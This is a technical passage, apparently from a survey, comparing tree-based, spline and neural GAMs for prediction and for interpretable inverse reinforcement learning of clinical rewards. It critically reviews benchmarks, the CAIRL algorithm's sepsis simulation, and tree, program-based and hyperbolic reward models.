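Disagreement between models is a poor guide to uncertainty outside the data if the models share an inductive bias. Suppose ten EBMs have values between 0.45 and 0.55 at 150 and are constant from there on. Their band is just as narrow at 200, although the data include no patients there. Ten ReLU networks that agree on 0.5 at 150 but have final slopes between −0.01 and +0.01 give a band from 0 to 1 at 200, even though the data are no more informative than in the first case.

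An exact Gaussian process avoids this, because its uncertainty grows with distance from the data until it reaches the level assumed before training. But its uncertainty is only reliable if distance is measured sensibly. Zhang and colleagues doubt the bands of one Gaussian-process GAM because the model first stretches and squeezes the inputs in a highly nonlinear way.

A program could use the band directly by maximizing its lower edge. For the ReLU networks, the lower edge falls from 0.5 at 150 to 0 at 200, so the program would keep the pressure near the recorded range. For the EBMs, the lower edge stays at 0.45, so maximizing it would not favor any pressure in that range over another. For tree-like curves, showing the number of patients at each value is more informative. Agarwal and colleagues do this with shaded bars behind the curve, dark where data are plentiful and white where there are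 almost none. A doctor can then see that the range from 150 to 200 has no patients, whatever the curve's shape.

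## Prediction experiments that compare kinds of shape function

The threshold at 65 mmHg and the rising tail show what each kind of curve can do, but not how much the choice matters with real data. Several teams have trained different kinds of GAM on the same records and compared the results. They tested ordinary prediction, where every record has a known outcome, not rewards.

### Nine algorithms on ten datasets

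In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang and colleagues trained nine GAM algorithms on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient died in hospital or a defendant reoffended. The datasets ranged from 457 to 284,807 cases. The algorithms were the EBM and its greedy version, cubic splines, the fused lasso, three forms of logistic regression, and two GAMs built with XGBoost, a package for boosted trees. XGBoost normally learns interactions, so the team limited each tree to a single split. The study did not include a NAM.

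The best algorithms were about equally accurate, measured again by AUC, on which guessing scores 50%. Averaged over the ten datasets, the EBM and the main XGBoost GAM scored 86.6%, splines 86.5% and the fused lasso 86.4%. XGBoost with deeper trees, which can learn interactions, also scored 86.6%. Ordinary logistic regression, whose curves are straight lines, scored 85.3%.

The curves were much less alike. On records of defendants in Florida, the greedy EBM showed no effect of race on the risk of reoffending, while splines showed a strong one. The spline curve for length of stay rose steeply, but the fused lasso's was flat. The three models' AUCs on these records were within 0.3 points of each other, much less than the variation between training runs, so there was no reason to prefer one set of curves based on accuracy.

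### Features with flat curves

This disagreement arises partly because the greedy EBM tends to put an effect shared by several features on just one of them, which can leave the curve for race flat.

Chang and colleagues measured how widely each model spreads its predictive power across its curves. They removed all of a model's curves, put them back one at a time, starting with the most useful, and plotted the test error, rescaled to run from 100 with no curves to 0 with all of them. The area under this line, as a percentage, is near 0 if one curve accounts for almost all of the drop in error and near 50 if all the curves contribute equally. The area averaged 20.4% for the EBM, 19.3% for splines, 17.2% for the fused lasso and 16.2% for the greedy EBM.

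A model that ignores a feature can be accurate overall but wrong for a small group. On American census data used to predict income, the greedy EBM's loss (a penalty for giving the actual outcome a low probability) was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". On the Florida records, the greedy EBM's loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6% higher for Asian defendants. The census result deserves more weight because the Florida records included only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy model did slightly better for the 11 Native American defendants.

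A reward function could have the same fault. If a measurement matters for only a few patients, a greedy algorithm may give it a flat curve, and a program that maximizes the reward would ignore the measurement when treating those patients.

### Real jumps and false jumps

Smoothing made some predictions worse in the intensive-care records with the filled-in oxygen measurements. Missing values of the PF ratio, which describes how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood, were filled in with the average, 332. The fused lasso and the EBM had the same sharp drop in risk at that value. The spline could not drop so sharply, and it underestimated the risk all the way from 300 to 600. The filled-in values therefore worsened predictions for the patients in that range whose PF ratios had actually been measured.

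On the same records, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure had dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225 mmHg that the splines and the fused lasso both missed. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively once they reach these thresholds, so patients just above a threshold do better than those just below.

However, trees can also produce false jumps. In another experiment, the team replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth spline curve. The EBM and the XGBoost GAM still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. This casts some doubt on the explanation of the dips in the real data, because trees produced sudden changes at two of the same three pressures when the outcomes contained no sudden treatment effect. A doctor who saw a jump at 225 in a tree-based plot would have reason to ask whether it also appears with a different kind of model.

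### Recovering a known curve

That artificial dataset was one of thirty. On real data nobody knows the true curves, so Chang and colleagues created data for which they did:

1. Train one GAM, the generator, on a real dataset.
2. Keep the real features, but replace the outcomes with new ones based on the generator.
3. Train all the algorithms on the new outcomes.
4. Measure how far each algorithm's curves are from the generator's, on average over the cases.

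The study used five generators (EBM, XGBoost, splines, fused lasso and logistic regression) on six datasets. Each algorithm tended to do best on data from its own kind of generator, which the study calls generator bias. A test would therefore favour splines if all the true curves were smooth, and trees if they were all stepped.

The team therefore used a worst-case score for fidelity, meaning how well a model reproduces the true patterns. On each artificial dataset, the algorithm with the most accurate curves gets 100 and the one with the least accurate gets 0. If the best is off by 0.1 on average and the worst by 0.5, an algorithm that is off by 0.3 gets 50. Each algorithm's final score is its lowest across the five generators.

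| Source of the features | Fused lasso | XGBoost | EBM | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 22.9 | 30.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Customer churn | 20.3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 86.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 69.7 |
| MIMIC-II | 62.9 | 73.9 | 61.2 | 72.7 |
| MIMIC-III | 65.2 | 70.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| Pneumonia | 64.4 | 60.2 | 40.0 | 3.6 |
| Average | 53.8 | 52.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 |

These numbers support trees less clearly than the study's conclusion suggests. The fused lasso, which is not a tree method, has the highest average. The two tree methods differ by 14 points, while the EBM leads splines by only 3, and splines beat the EBM on four of the six datasets, including both sets of intensive-care records. Three of the five generators also produce stepped curves, so jumps could cause a bad worst-case result for splines on any of those three.

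The evidence against splines is stronger on whether high accuracy indicates that the curves are right. For each artificial dataset, Chang and colleagues ranked the algorithms by AUC and by fidelity, then counted how many places each algorithm dropped from the first ranking to the second. An algorithm that came second on AUC and fifth on fidelity would score 3, and one that ranked higher on fidelity than on AUC would score 0. The average was 1.22 for splines, 0.62 for XGBoost, 0.50 for the fused lasso and 0.47 for the EBM, so someone who chose a spline model for its accuracy would be the most likely to get misleading plots. The drop for splines was largest when the true curves had jumps.

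They also estimated fidelity without artificial outcomes. They trained each algorithm five times on random halves of the training data and averaged the predictions. Averaging removes most of the error that comes from the particular sample. The remaining error is mostly systematic error and noise in the outcomes, and the noise is the same for every algorithm. XGBoost had the lowest systematic error, followed by the fused lasso, but the predictions of both varied a lot between samples. Splines and the EBM had more systematic error but were more stable. Stability might matter more than low systematic error when there are only a few hundred recorded treatment decisions.

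The study recommends tree-based GAMs because they did best over six rankings, which also covered accuracy, the use of many features and the detection of anomalies. The ranks, where lower is better, sum to 12.5 for the EBM, 13 for XGBoost, 17 for the fused lasso and 22 for splines. All six rankings count equally in these sums, but someone who cared mainly about the worst-case fidelity of the curves would have no reason to prefer the EBM to the fused lasso. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out the small datasets common in research on splines, where assuming smoothness may make up for the lack of data.

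### Comparisons of accuracy since then

In the original NAM study, Agarwal and colleagues found that NAMs were about as accurate as EBMs. Chang and colleagues compared NODE-GAM with EBMs and splines on eight medium-sized datasets. Splines had the best average rank (5.3, against 5.8 for NODE-GAM and 5.9 for the EBM), though the differences were often smaller than the variation between runs. On six larger datasets, NODE-GAM was up to 7% better than the EBM.

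Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) were consistently the most accurate at predicting numerical outcomes, but no ranking held across the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The only GAMs tested were the EBM and one neural model, so the study does not compare trees with splines. Its results do suggest that Chang and colleagues, whose ten datasets all had yes-or-no outcomes, might have found larger differences if some had had numerical outcomes.

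The most detailed recent figures, in *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026), support the same conclusion. The paper introduces a GAM built by boosting trees whose leaves contain cubic polynomials instead of constants, and compares it with other GAMs on eleven datasets. The table gives the average squared error on the six datasets with a numerical outcome, so lower is better.

| Data | Linear | Splines | NAM | Boosted line segments | EBM | ParamBoost |
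|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Concrete strength | 112.9 | 113.0 | 52.2 | 34.0 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Power plant output | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 17.8 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| Heating load | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Protein structure | 27.2 | 27.2 | 24.2 | 24.7 | 23.5 | 23.6 |
| Year of a song | 90.4 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 85.4 |

The splines did badly in this comparison, but something was probably wrong with how the software was set up, so these results are very weak evidence about splines. The spline column is almost identical to the linear one. Each spline had up to ten knots, so it should have fitted the training data clearly better than a straight line, but the training error on concrete was 106.3 for splines and 106.5 for the linear model. On a dataset of London journeys, the spline model did far worse than logistic regression.

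The NAM column also needs some caution. On concrete, the NAM's training error was 48.9, hardly lower than its test error of 52.2, while the EBM's training error was only 14.5. The NAM underfit the training data, and a different training procedure or the jumpier ExU units might have helped. The two models differed much less on the yes-or-no datasets. They tied on credit card fraud, and on diabetes the EBM's loss was 0.379 and the NAM's was 0.387.

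The comparison with boosted line segments is more informative about the effect of using trees, because that model is also fitted by boosting but its curves cannot jump. It beat the EBM on heating load and came close on house prices and song years. So part of the EBM's advantage over NAMs probably comes from boosting, which works well with little tuning, rather than from the ability to jump. The EBM was clearly ahead on power plant output and led by a smaller margin on concrete.

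Salvadé and Hillel also tested smoothness directly, by predicting whether travellers walked, cycled, drove or took public transport on 81,086 London journeys. Without any constraint, ParamBoost had a loss of 0.6734. Requiring curves with no jumps or kinks raised the loss to 0.6749. With all their constraints, including that a longer or more expensive journey is never more attractive, it was 0.6757. The EBM's loss on the same data was 0.677, so the smooth curves predicted these journeys at least as well as the EBM did.

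This experiment is closer to reward learning than the others because its data are people's choices. The model gives each way of travelling a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula that the maximum entropy approach uses for a single decision. The constraints also removed stretches of the cycling curve that implied some people prefer a longer ride. The team first assumed that an extra minute matters less on a long journey than on a short one, but they reversed this constraint for bus and rail because the data suggested the opposite. Anyone who imposes a shape on a reward should check it against the data in the same way.

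Neural models have an advantage when there are very many features. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), neural GA2Ms limited to 50 pairs were more accurate than the pairwise versions of the EBM and NODE-GAM on two such datasets. But with only 50 features and no pairs, the neural models were worse than other GAMs. Rewards for intensive care usually involve a few dozen measurements at most, so the advantage with very many features matters little there.

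These benchmarks mainly measure accuracy, which Chang and colleagues had already found to be a poor guide to how faithful the curves are. Work on fidelity has been more scattered. Xiong and colleagues found that a NAM accurately recovered the true curve when it was a smooth wave and there was no interaction, but this does not test jumps. *dnamite* (2025) presents software for a type of NAM that, according to earlier work by its developers, recovers shape functions more accurately than standard NAMs. A fair comparison would test NAMs, modern splines and trees on the thirty artificial datasets, with equal numbers of smooth and jumpy generators.

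### Whole regions missing from training

Dimitriadis and colleagues make the strongest recent case for splines. They first tested their spline GA2M on 300 datasets against about thirty other models, most of them not interpretable. Without any tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in both kinds of classification.

Then they removed whole regions from the training data. For each of 40 datasets, an evolutionary algorithm searched for the connected region where a simple model trained on the rest of the data predicted worst. The team trained the spline model and LightGBM, an unrestricted boosted-tree model, on the remaining data and tested both in the removed regions. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative, with no lower limit, for anything worse.

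The comparison kept 22 of the 40 datasets, excluding those where both models failed in the missing region, both succeeded easily, or neither had learned the ordinary data. On 18 of the 22, the spline model's R² fell by less than LightGBM's. For concrete strength, the spline model's R² fell from 0.93 to 0.75, while LightGBM's fell from 0.91 to 0.48. On average, the spline model's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's (95% interval 0.048 to 0.488, p = 0.006).

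That mean depends heavily on two datasets, and the median difference is only about 0.12. The largest difference, 2.1, is for laptop prices, where the spline model scored −0.01 in the missing region and LightGBM −2.36. Neither model did better than predicting the average, so by the team's rule this dataset should have been left out. Without it, the mean difference falls to 0.158, though a one-sided t-test still gives a p-value of about 0.03.

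The excluded datasets are more worrying. On two datasets of computer activity, both models failed, but LightGBM's R² was about −5.6, while the spline model's was −111 on one and −232 on the other. An R² of −111 means a squared error 112 times that of predicting the average. Adding these two datasets to the 22 would turn the spline model's mean advantage of 0.247 into a mean disadvantage of about 13.6. Excluding cases where both models are useless is reasonable when asking which one usually does better, but those cases are relevant to how badly a model can go wrong. A tree's predictions stay roughly within the range of the outcomes it was trained on, whereas a spline's can go far outside that range where there are no data to constrain them.

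The experiment also does not show whether smoothness produced the spline model's typical advantage. The spline model has smooth curves and interactions between at most two features, while LightGBM has steps and unlimited interactions. Additivity alone could help, because the removed regions lie inside the data and any GAM can combine effects learned from different patients. An EBM would therefore have been a more useful comparison than LightGBM.

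The evidence only partly supports the early preference for trees. EBMs remain among the most accurate GAMs for numerical outcomes and are good at exposing faults in the data. But smooth or continuous curves can be as accurate, and nobody has shown that tree-based curves are generally closer to the truth.

### From predictions to rewards

The choice of NODE-GAM for CAIRL goes back to this research. Chang and colleagues justify NODE-GAM's tree-like design by saying that real data contain quick jumps, citing *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* as support. That claim is about outcomes such as the risk of death, and the functions that describe doctors' goals may be shaped differently.

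A curve can also fit the data accurately and still be a bad reward. Suppose a hospital took the EBM's risk curve for the PF ratio and used its negative as a reward. The records do contain a drop in risk at 332, so a program would try to bring patients to exactly 332, even from slightly healthier values. The spline, which smoothed the drop away, would give less incentive to do this. Similarly, the dips in the blood pressure curve would reward raising a patient's pressure just past 200, although patients there do better because of treatment, not the pressure. IRL avoids this mistake because it learns from choices instead of deaths. However, if an adversarial method compares real records with simulated ones, the classifier could learn that a value of exactly 332 indicates a real record, and a tree-like reward could easily represent that as a spike.

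The larger difference is that a program that maximizes a reward changes which states occur, while AUC and the fidelity score are averages over the patients in the data. Suppose a reward curve is correct except above 200 mmHg, where it is too high by 1, and 1% of recorded patients have pressures that high. Its average error is 0.01, which would look excellent in any of these comparisons. If the program moves half of its patients above 200 because the reward is higher there, the average error over all its patients rises to 0.5.

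If the curve were instead too low by 1 above 200, its fidelity score would be the same, because the score ignores the direction of errors. The program would then avoid those pressures, which is probably what the doctor wants. In a reward function, errors that overrate a rare state are much more dangerous than errors that underrate it.

The results for missing regions are hard to apply to reward functions. In prediction, a model with a smaller typical error and an occasional very large one may be a good choice, because nothing steers the data towards the large error. A program that maximizes a spline reward would move towards that error if it made the reward too high. Tree-like curves limit how high such an error can be, but they can still be wrong in a region without data.

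## Simulated decision problems with a known reward

Nobody knows a real doctor's true reward, so researchers cannot use hospital records to check whether a learned reward is correct. In a simulation, they write the reward themselves, work out how an expert would act on it, and give the algorithm only the expert's behaviour. Chang and colleagues tested CAIRL this way, in what appears to be the only experiment that compares a learned GAM reward with a known one.

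### Rewarding predicted outcomes

CAIRL takes its central idea from counterfactual IRL (CIRL). Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, proposed explaining a doctor's choices by what she expects each treatment to do. CIRL predicts the next measurements under every possible treatment a, given the patient's history h, and the reward is a weighted sum of those predictions. In their example, the outcomes are tumour volume U and side effects Z:

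r(h, a) = w₁E[U|h, a] + w₂E[Z|h, a].

Suppose a doctor who looks one step ahead expects a treatment to lower tumour volume by 0.2 and raise side effects by 0.3, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With weights of −0.7 on tumour volume and −0.3 on side effects, treating changes the reward by 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05, so she gives the treatment. If the weights are swapped, the change is 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15 and she doesn't. Bica and colleagues claim only that the weights describe how doctors in effect behave, not that doctors do this arithmetic.

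CIRL starts with random weights and finds the best policy for them. It then compares the discounted total of each outcome under that policy with the expert's total, adjusts the weights to favour the expert, and repeats until the totals nearly match. In a simulation with 10,000 patients and true weights of −0.3 and −0.7, the learned policy scored −2.89, compared with −2.72 for the expert and between −3.23 and −3.78 for four other methods.

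The true reward in that simulation was linear, as CIRL assumes. Bica and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and suggest using medical knowledge to define nonlinear features, but that requires knowing the right temperature range in advance. Chang and colleagues instead replaced the weighted sum with a GAM.

### The CAIRL algorithm

For hospital records, CAIRL has these steps:

1. Train a network to predict the doctors' treatment from the patient's history. This is the cloned policy.
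2. Train a second network, the transition model, to predict the next measurements from the history and a treatment.
3. Let an imitating policy choose treatments for recorded patients, and predict the results with the transition model.
4. Train a classifier, which contains the GAM reward, to tell recorded steps from generated ones.
5. Update the imitating policy so that it earns more of the current reward.
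6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then plot the curves of the reward.

Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, so without a correction the transition model could predict that the drugs make patients worse. Each recorded step is therefore weighted by P(a)/π_E(a|h), the overall frequency of the treatment divided by its probability for that patient under the cloned policy.

Suppose a quarter of patients are very sick, and doctors treat half of them but only 10% of the others, so 20% of all patients are treated. The weights for very sick patients are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if treated and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if untreated. For the other patients, they are 2 and 0.89. After weighting, 20% of each group counts as treated, so treatment is no longer related to severity. This works only if the records contain everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors also react to how a patient looks and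 the records don't include this, the weights cannot correct for it.

The imitating policy uses soft Q-learning. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), and the policy chooses treatments by the maximum entropy formula, with α as the temperature. After a step from s to s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r(s′) + Σ π(a′|s′)(Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)),

where the sum runs over the possible next treatments a′. Chang and colleagues print this without the α before the logarithm, probably by mistake. With hospital records they set γ to 1, so the discount factor missing from their formulas makes no difference there.

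CAIRL limits the effect of bad predictions in two more ways. When the policy picks the treatment that the doctor gave, CAIRL uses the recorded next state instead of the predicted one. It also gives predicted steps half the weight of recorded ones when training the policy.

The classifier calculates

D = g(s′) + h(s′) − h(s) − log π(a|s),

and its probability that a step is real is 1/(1 + e^(−D)). Both g, the reward, and h, the shaping term, are NODE-GAMs. Suppose g(s′) is −0.5, the two h terms cancel, and the imitating policy had a 25% chance of choosing this treatment. Then D = −0.5 + 1.39 = 0.89, and the probability is 0.71. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so it is 0.35 if the step is real and 1.23 if it is generated. Training to reduce this loss raises the curves in g at measurements that are more common after the doctors' choices than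 after the policy's.

Chang and colleagues leave age, other fixed characteristics and past doses out of the classifier. This avoids curves for features that treatment cannot change. But the reward has no curve for the dose, so it cannot capture a doctor's reluctance to use a drug unless the drug's harm appears in a measurement.

Adversarial training is unstable, so training also penalizes the policy for differing from the cloned policy. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' choice probabilities differ. The weight λ starts at 10 and falls steadily to 0 by the middle of training. On hospital records, training largely failed without this penalty. Chang and colleagues also tried adding noise to the measurements and labelling recorded steps as slightly less than certain to be real, which keeps the classifier from becoming overconfident.

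Before comparing a learned reward with the true one, they shift its average to zero and choose the multiplier m that minimizes

Σ_j Σ_v c(v) |f_j(v) − m f̂_j(v)|.

Here f_j is the true curve for feature j, f̂_j is the learned curve, and c(v) is the number of times the value v occurs in the expert's data. The distance between the two rewards is the error that remains after scaling. The same multiplier applies to all the curves, so a wrong trade-off between them still adds to the distance.

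### The sepsis experiment

Oberst and Sontag published the sepsis simulator in 2019. The state consists of heart rate and systolic blood pressure (three levels each), oxygen (two levels), glucose (five levels), whether the patient has diabetes, and which of three treatments are on. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 8 = 1,440 states, and the 8 combinations of treatments are the actions. A trajectory lasts at most 20 steps. Chang and colleagues added a noise feature, calculated the optimal policy exactly, and generated 5,000 trajectories from it.

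The simulations use two true rewards. The additive one combines the curves for heart rate, blood pressure and glucose given at the start with a penalty of 1 for low oxygen. The linear one subtracts 0.3 per level of heart rate and 0.4 per level of blood pressure, and adds 0.6 for normal oxygen and 0.2 per level of glucose. A doctor maximizing the linear reward would aim for low blood pressure and very high glucose, which is medically absurd but doesn't invalidate a comparison of methods.

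The table shows results for γ = 0.9. The return is the learned policy's total discounted reward under the true reward function, so higher is better.

| Learned reward | Additive truth: return | Distance | Linear truth: return | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | −7.637 | | 1.629 | |
| Linear, next state | −6.449 | 0.471 | 1.698 | 0.016 |
| Neural network, next state | −0.947 | | 1.687 | |
| GAM, current state | −0.931 | 0.358 | 1.670 | 0.210 |
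| GAM, next state (CAIRL) | −0.894 | 0.282 | 1.682 | 0.073 |
| Expert | −0.883 | 0 | 1.708 | 0 |

When the true reward was additive, the linear rewards led to very poor policies, while the GAM came within 0.011 of the expert, less than the reported uncertainty of 0.013. A neural network that rewarded the current state earned −0.919, so restricting the GAM to separate curves did not hurt performance here, as expected when the true reward has no interactions.

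The curves were less accurate than the returns would lead one to expect. Chang and colleagues describe the linear model's lines as flat, so its distance of 0.471 is about what a constant reward would get. That is close to the worst possible result, because the multiplier can always shrink a model's curves to zero. CAIRL's GAM removed only about 40% of this error. Its four plots had the right shapes, so most of the remaining error must lie in their relative heights, which determine how the doctor weighs one abnormal measurement against another.

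Returns did not reliably indicate which plots were correct. Only CAIRL's GAM correctly showed the middle level of glucose as best, but the return for the GAM on the current state was only 0.037 lower. With γ = 0.5, all four GAM and neural network versions had returns between −0.362 and −0.357, compared with −0.356 for the expert, but the distances of the two GAMs were 0.345 for the next state and 0.421 for the current state.

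When the true reward was linear and γ = 0.9, the linear model recovered the curves better than the GAM, as expected. At γ = 0.5 the GAM did better, with a distance of 0.195 compared with 0.343 for the linear model. The linear model had learned a reward that favoured low glucose, whereas the true reward favoured high glucose. Its policy still earned almost exactly as much reward as the expert's, so the glucose curve must have had little effect on the choices.

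The curves may have been worse at γ = 0.5 because a short-sighted expert's behaviour contains less information about effects that take several steps to appear. Another possible reason is that the code, like the printed formula, omits the discount factor from the shaping term, which would distort the reward curves. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Chang and colleagues credit what-if reasoning for CAIRL's advantage over the version that rewards the current state. The curves support this, since the GAM's distance was lower with the next state for both true rewards and both discount factors. But both true rewards were functions of the next state, so the test favoured CAIRL. The returns are mixed. The neural network had a lower return with the next state, and so did the older linear method (−7.637 for CIRL against −6.112 for the version without what-if reasoning).

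### What the simulation did not test

The true reward had no interactions, so the experiment cannot show what CAIRL does when a doctor's goals are not additive. A simple test would be to subtract another 0.5 from the reward when blood pressure and oxygen are both low, and see which curves change.

The experiment also provides no evidence about smoothness or flat tails. The oxygen curve has only two levels, so it is always a straight line, and even the glucose curve has just five points. With oxygen included, the whole additive reward is only 10 numbers. NODE-GAM used at least 100 trees to represent them, but a NAM, an EBM or a lookup table could have done so just as well. The results are therefore evidence for additive rewards but not for building them from trees.

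Chang and colleagues tested only part of the algorithm in simulation. They gave CAIRL the simulator's exact transition probabilities and solved for the best policy exactly, as they had for the expert. They used neither input noise nor softened labels. They therefore used the propensity weights, soft Q-learning and the penalty for leaving the cloned policy only with hospital records, where nobody could check the learned reward. The simulated expert also never made a mistake, whereas two real doctors may treat the same patient differently.

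They evaluated each learned reward only in the environment it came from, so they did not test transfer, which is the main argument for learning goals instead of rules. They could have removed one of the three treatments, or changed its effects, and trained a new policy on the old reward. Fu and colleagues ran this kind of test in their robot experiment.

The published plots show the four measurements but not the noise feature. The expert's behaviour cannot determine the noise feature's curve, so it would be useful to know whether NODE-GAM left it flat.

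### Trees learned from preferences

A decision tree is also readable, and it can represent interactions. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned tree-structured rewards from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Each leaf assigns one reward to a region of states and actions. In their smallest example, the reward is −1 if the state s is below 0.5. If s is at least 0.5, the reward is 0 when the action a is below 0.6 and 1 otherwise. The action matters only when s is high, so the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − (−1) + (−1) = 1, and no GAM can equal this tree.

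The method first converts the preferences into a score for each trajectory. It then divides each score evenly among the trajectory's steps and sets each leaf's reward to the average score of the steps in that leaf. It grows the tree by repeatedly choosing the split that most improves the fit, then prunes it, balancing how well the tree predicts the preferences against its size.

Bewley and Lecue tried this on four control tasks with about 600 comparisons per task, which would take one person roughly an hour. When a program used the true reward to supply the preferences, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. When 62 people supplied the preferences, the method succeeded at balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft but failed at a maze and at driving a car to a goal.

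The problem with the car was visible in the tree, which penalized moving more than about 1.7 units up or down from the starting position and, in some regions, rewarded facing away from the goal. In most of the successful recordings, the goal lay straight ahead, so the car rarely left a narrow corridor, and the method wrongly treated staying there as part of the task. A GAM trained on the same scores would probably have made a similar mistake, which a reader could also have noticed as a peak in the middle of its curve for vertical position.

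Trees are easier to read when a goal consists of a few conditions that must hold together, and GAMs are easier when many measurements each matter somewhat. In the maze, the aim is to reach one region containing food. A GAM with a horizontal and a vertical curve cannot reward that region alone, because it must also raise the reward along the same row or column. Bewley and Lecue's tree represented this goal with nine leaves. But a tree needs 90 leaves to represent the additive sepsis reward exactly, one for each combination of the four measurements, while the GAM needs four short curves.

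Bewley and Lecue found that none of the trees learned from human preferences split on an action, so all those rewards depended only on the state. This supports the choice of a state-only reward in CAIRL. They are wary of generalizing from the result, which comes from four control tasks and may not hold in intensive care, where a drug's side effects might well matter in themselves.

Later work applied trees to larger problems. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) proposes trees trained by gradient descent, like those in NODE-GAM, except that each tree can use more than one feature. They are meant to work directly on images, where a GAM would be of little use because a curve for the brightness of a single pixel has no meaning. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learns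 rewards from comparisons of simulated flights by three artificial judges. Each judge uses only some of the 30 available features, so much of the problem is finding out which ones matter. A GAM would have the same problem, and a penalty that flattens unnecessary curves, like the one in the fused lasso, might help.

### Rewards written as programs

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, had a language model write the reward as a short Python program. Given states from expert and random behaviour, the model writes several candidate programs. Each candidate's fitness score comes from the same kind of classifier loss as in AIRL, which favours programs that give high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others. The language model then revises the better candidates, using examples they got wrong. In some tasks, a policy trained on the best program supplies new examples of behaviour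 that should get low rewards.

GRACE did well on tasks where the state has a simple description. On a set of grid-world tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time with eight demonstrations per task. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 95% of the time, and an adversarial method with 2,000 demonstrations per task succeeded 31% of the time. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, policies trained on GRACE's rewards scored about 2,100, compared with 2,212 for the true reward. GRACE did worse on a humanoid robot with many more measurements, where it scored at most 5,921 and AIRL scored 6,512.

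The reward that Sapora and colleagues print for Hopper is a GAM, although they do not call it one. Every line of the program adds or subtracts a multiple of max(0, x) or min(0, x) for a single feature x. Adding up the lines gives these curves, each of which is 0 at x = 0:

| Feature number | Below zero | Above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Rises with slope 2.5 | Falls with slope 2 |
| 5 | Rises with slope 1 | Rises with slope 3 |
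| 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 | Flat | Falls with slope 1 |

These curves contradict the program's comments. According to the comments, features 0 and 1 get a strong bonus for negative values, because expert states usually have them. In the code, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the reward is higher near zero and the penalty is largest for negative values. Someone who read only the comments would have misunderstood the reward, but a plot of the curve would have shown the mistake. The tail of the curve for feature 5 also rises without limit. This feature is forward speed in the standard version of the task, so the tail may be harmless there, but it would be dangerous in a reward for blood pressure.

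Other GRACE programs are not additive. One rewards setting a phone's timer, and part of its reward depends on how many digits are correct before the first error. If the goal is 500 (five minutes), a correct first digit adds 0.23, and a correct second digit adds another 0.23 only if the first is also correct. The code for this interaction is easy to follow, but a GA2M would need a heat map to show it.

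Programs also mix what the expert wants with hints that make learning easier. AIRL has a separate term to absorb this shaping, but GRACE's classifier does not. When a reward trains policies poorly, Sapora and colleagues ask the language model to reshape it so that it rises steadily along the expert's path. This can speed up learning considerably, but a reader of the final program may mistake a hint for a goal. Sapora and colleagues also report programs that missed part of the goal. One ignored the order in which two doors had to be opened, and another rewarded picking up and dropping two objects regardless of where they ended up.

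### Distance-based rewards

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base the reward on the distance between the state's features φ and a learned ideal point θ. The first version uses ordinary Euclidean distance:

r(s) = −½ Σ_j (φ_j(s) − θ_j)².

This is a GAM in which every curve is an upside-down parabola with its peak at θ_j. It solves the temperature problem with one number per feature. However, all the parabolas have the same width, so the reward can represent each feature's ideal value but not how much that feature matters. It cannot leave a curve flat for a feature the expert ignores. When deriving the training loss, Rusu and colleagues treat the squared features as a constant and drop them, although they vary from state to state. If their software also drops them from the reward, the parabolas become straight lines, but the reward is still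 additive.

The second version measures distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space where volume grows exponentially with distance from a point. This reward is not additive. For example, with two features, an ideal point at (0, 0) and a curvature of −1, the reward is 0 at the ideal point, −0.388 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), and −0.657 at (1, 1). The mixed difference is −0.657 + 0.388 + 0.388 + 0 = 0.12, so the penalty for being off on both features is slightly smaller than the sum of the two separate penalties.

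Rusu and colleagues tested both versions on Objectworld, a grid with coloured objects. A cell is worth 1 if it is close to objects of two particular colours, −1 if it is close only to the first colour, and 0 otherwise. The mixed difference is 1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 2, so the true reward contains an interaction. The hyperbolic rewards produced better policies than the Euclidean, linear and neural network rewards, both in the original grids and after the objects had moved.

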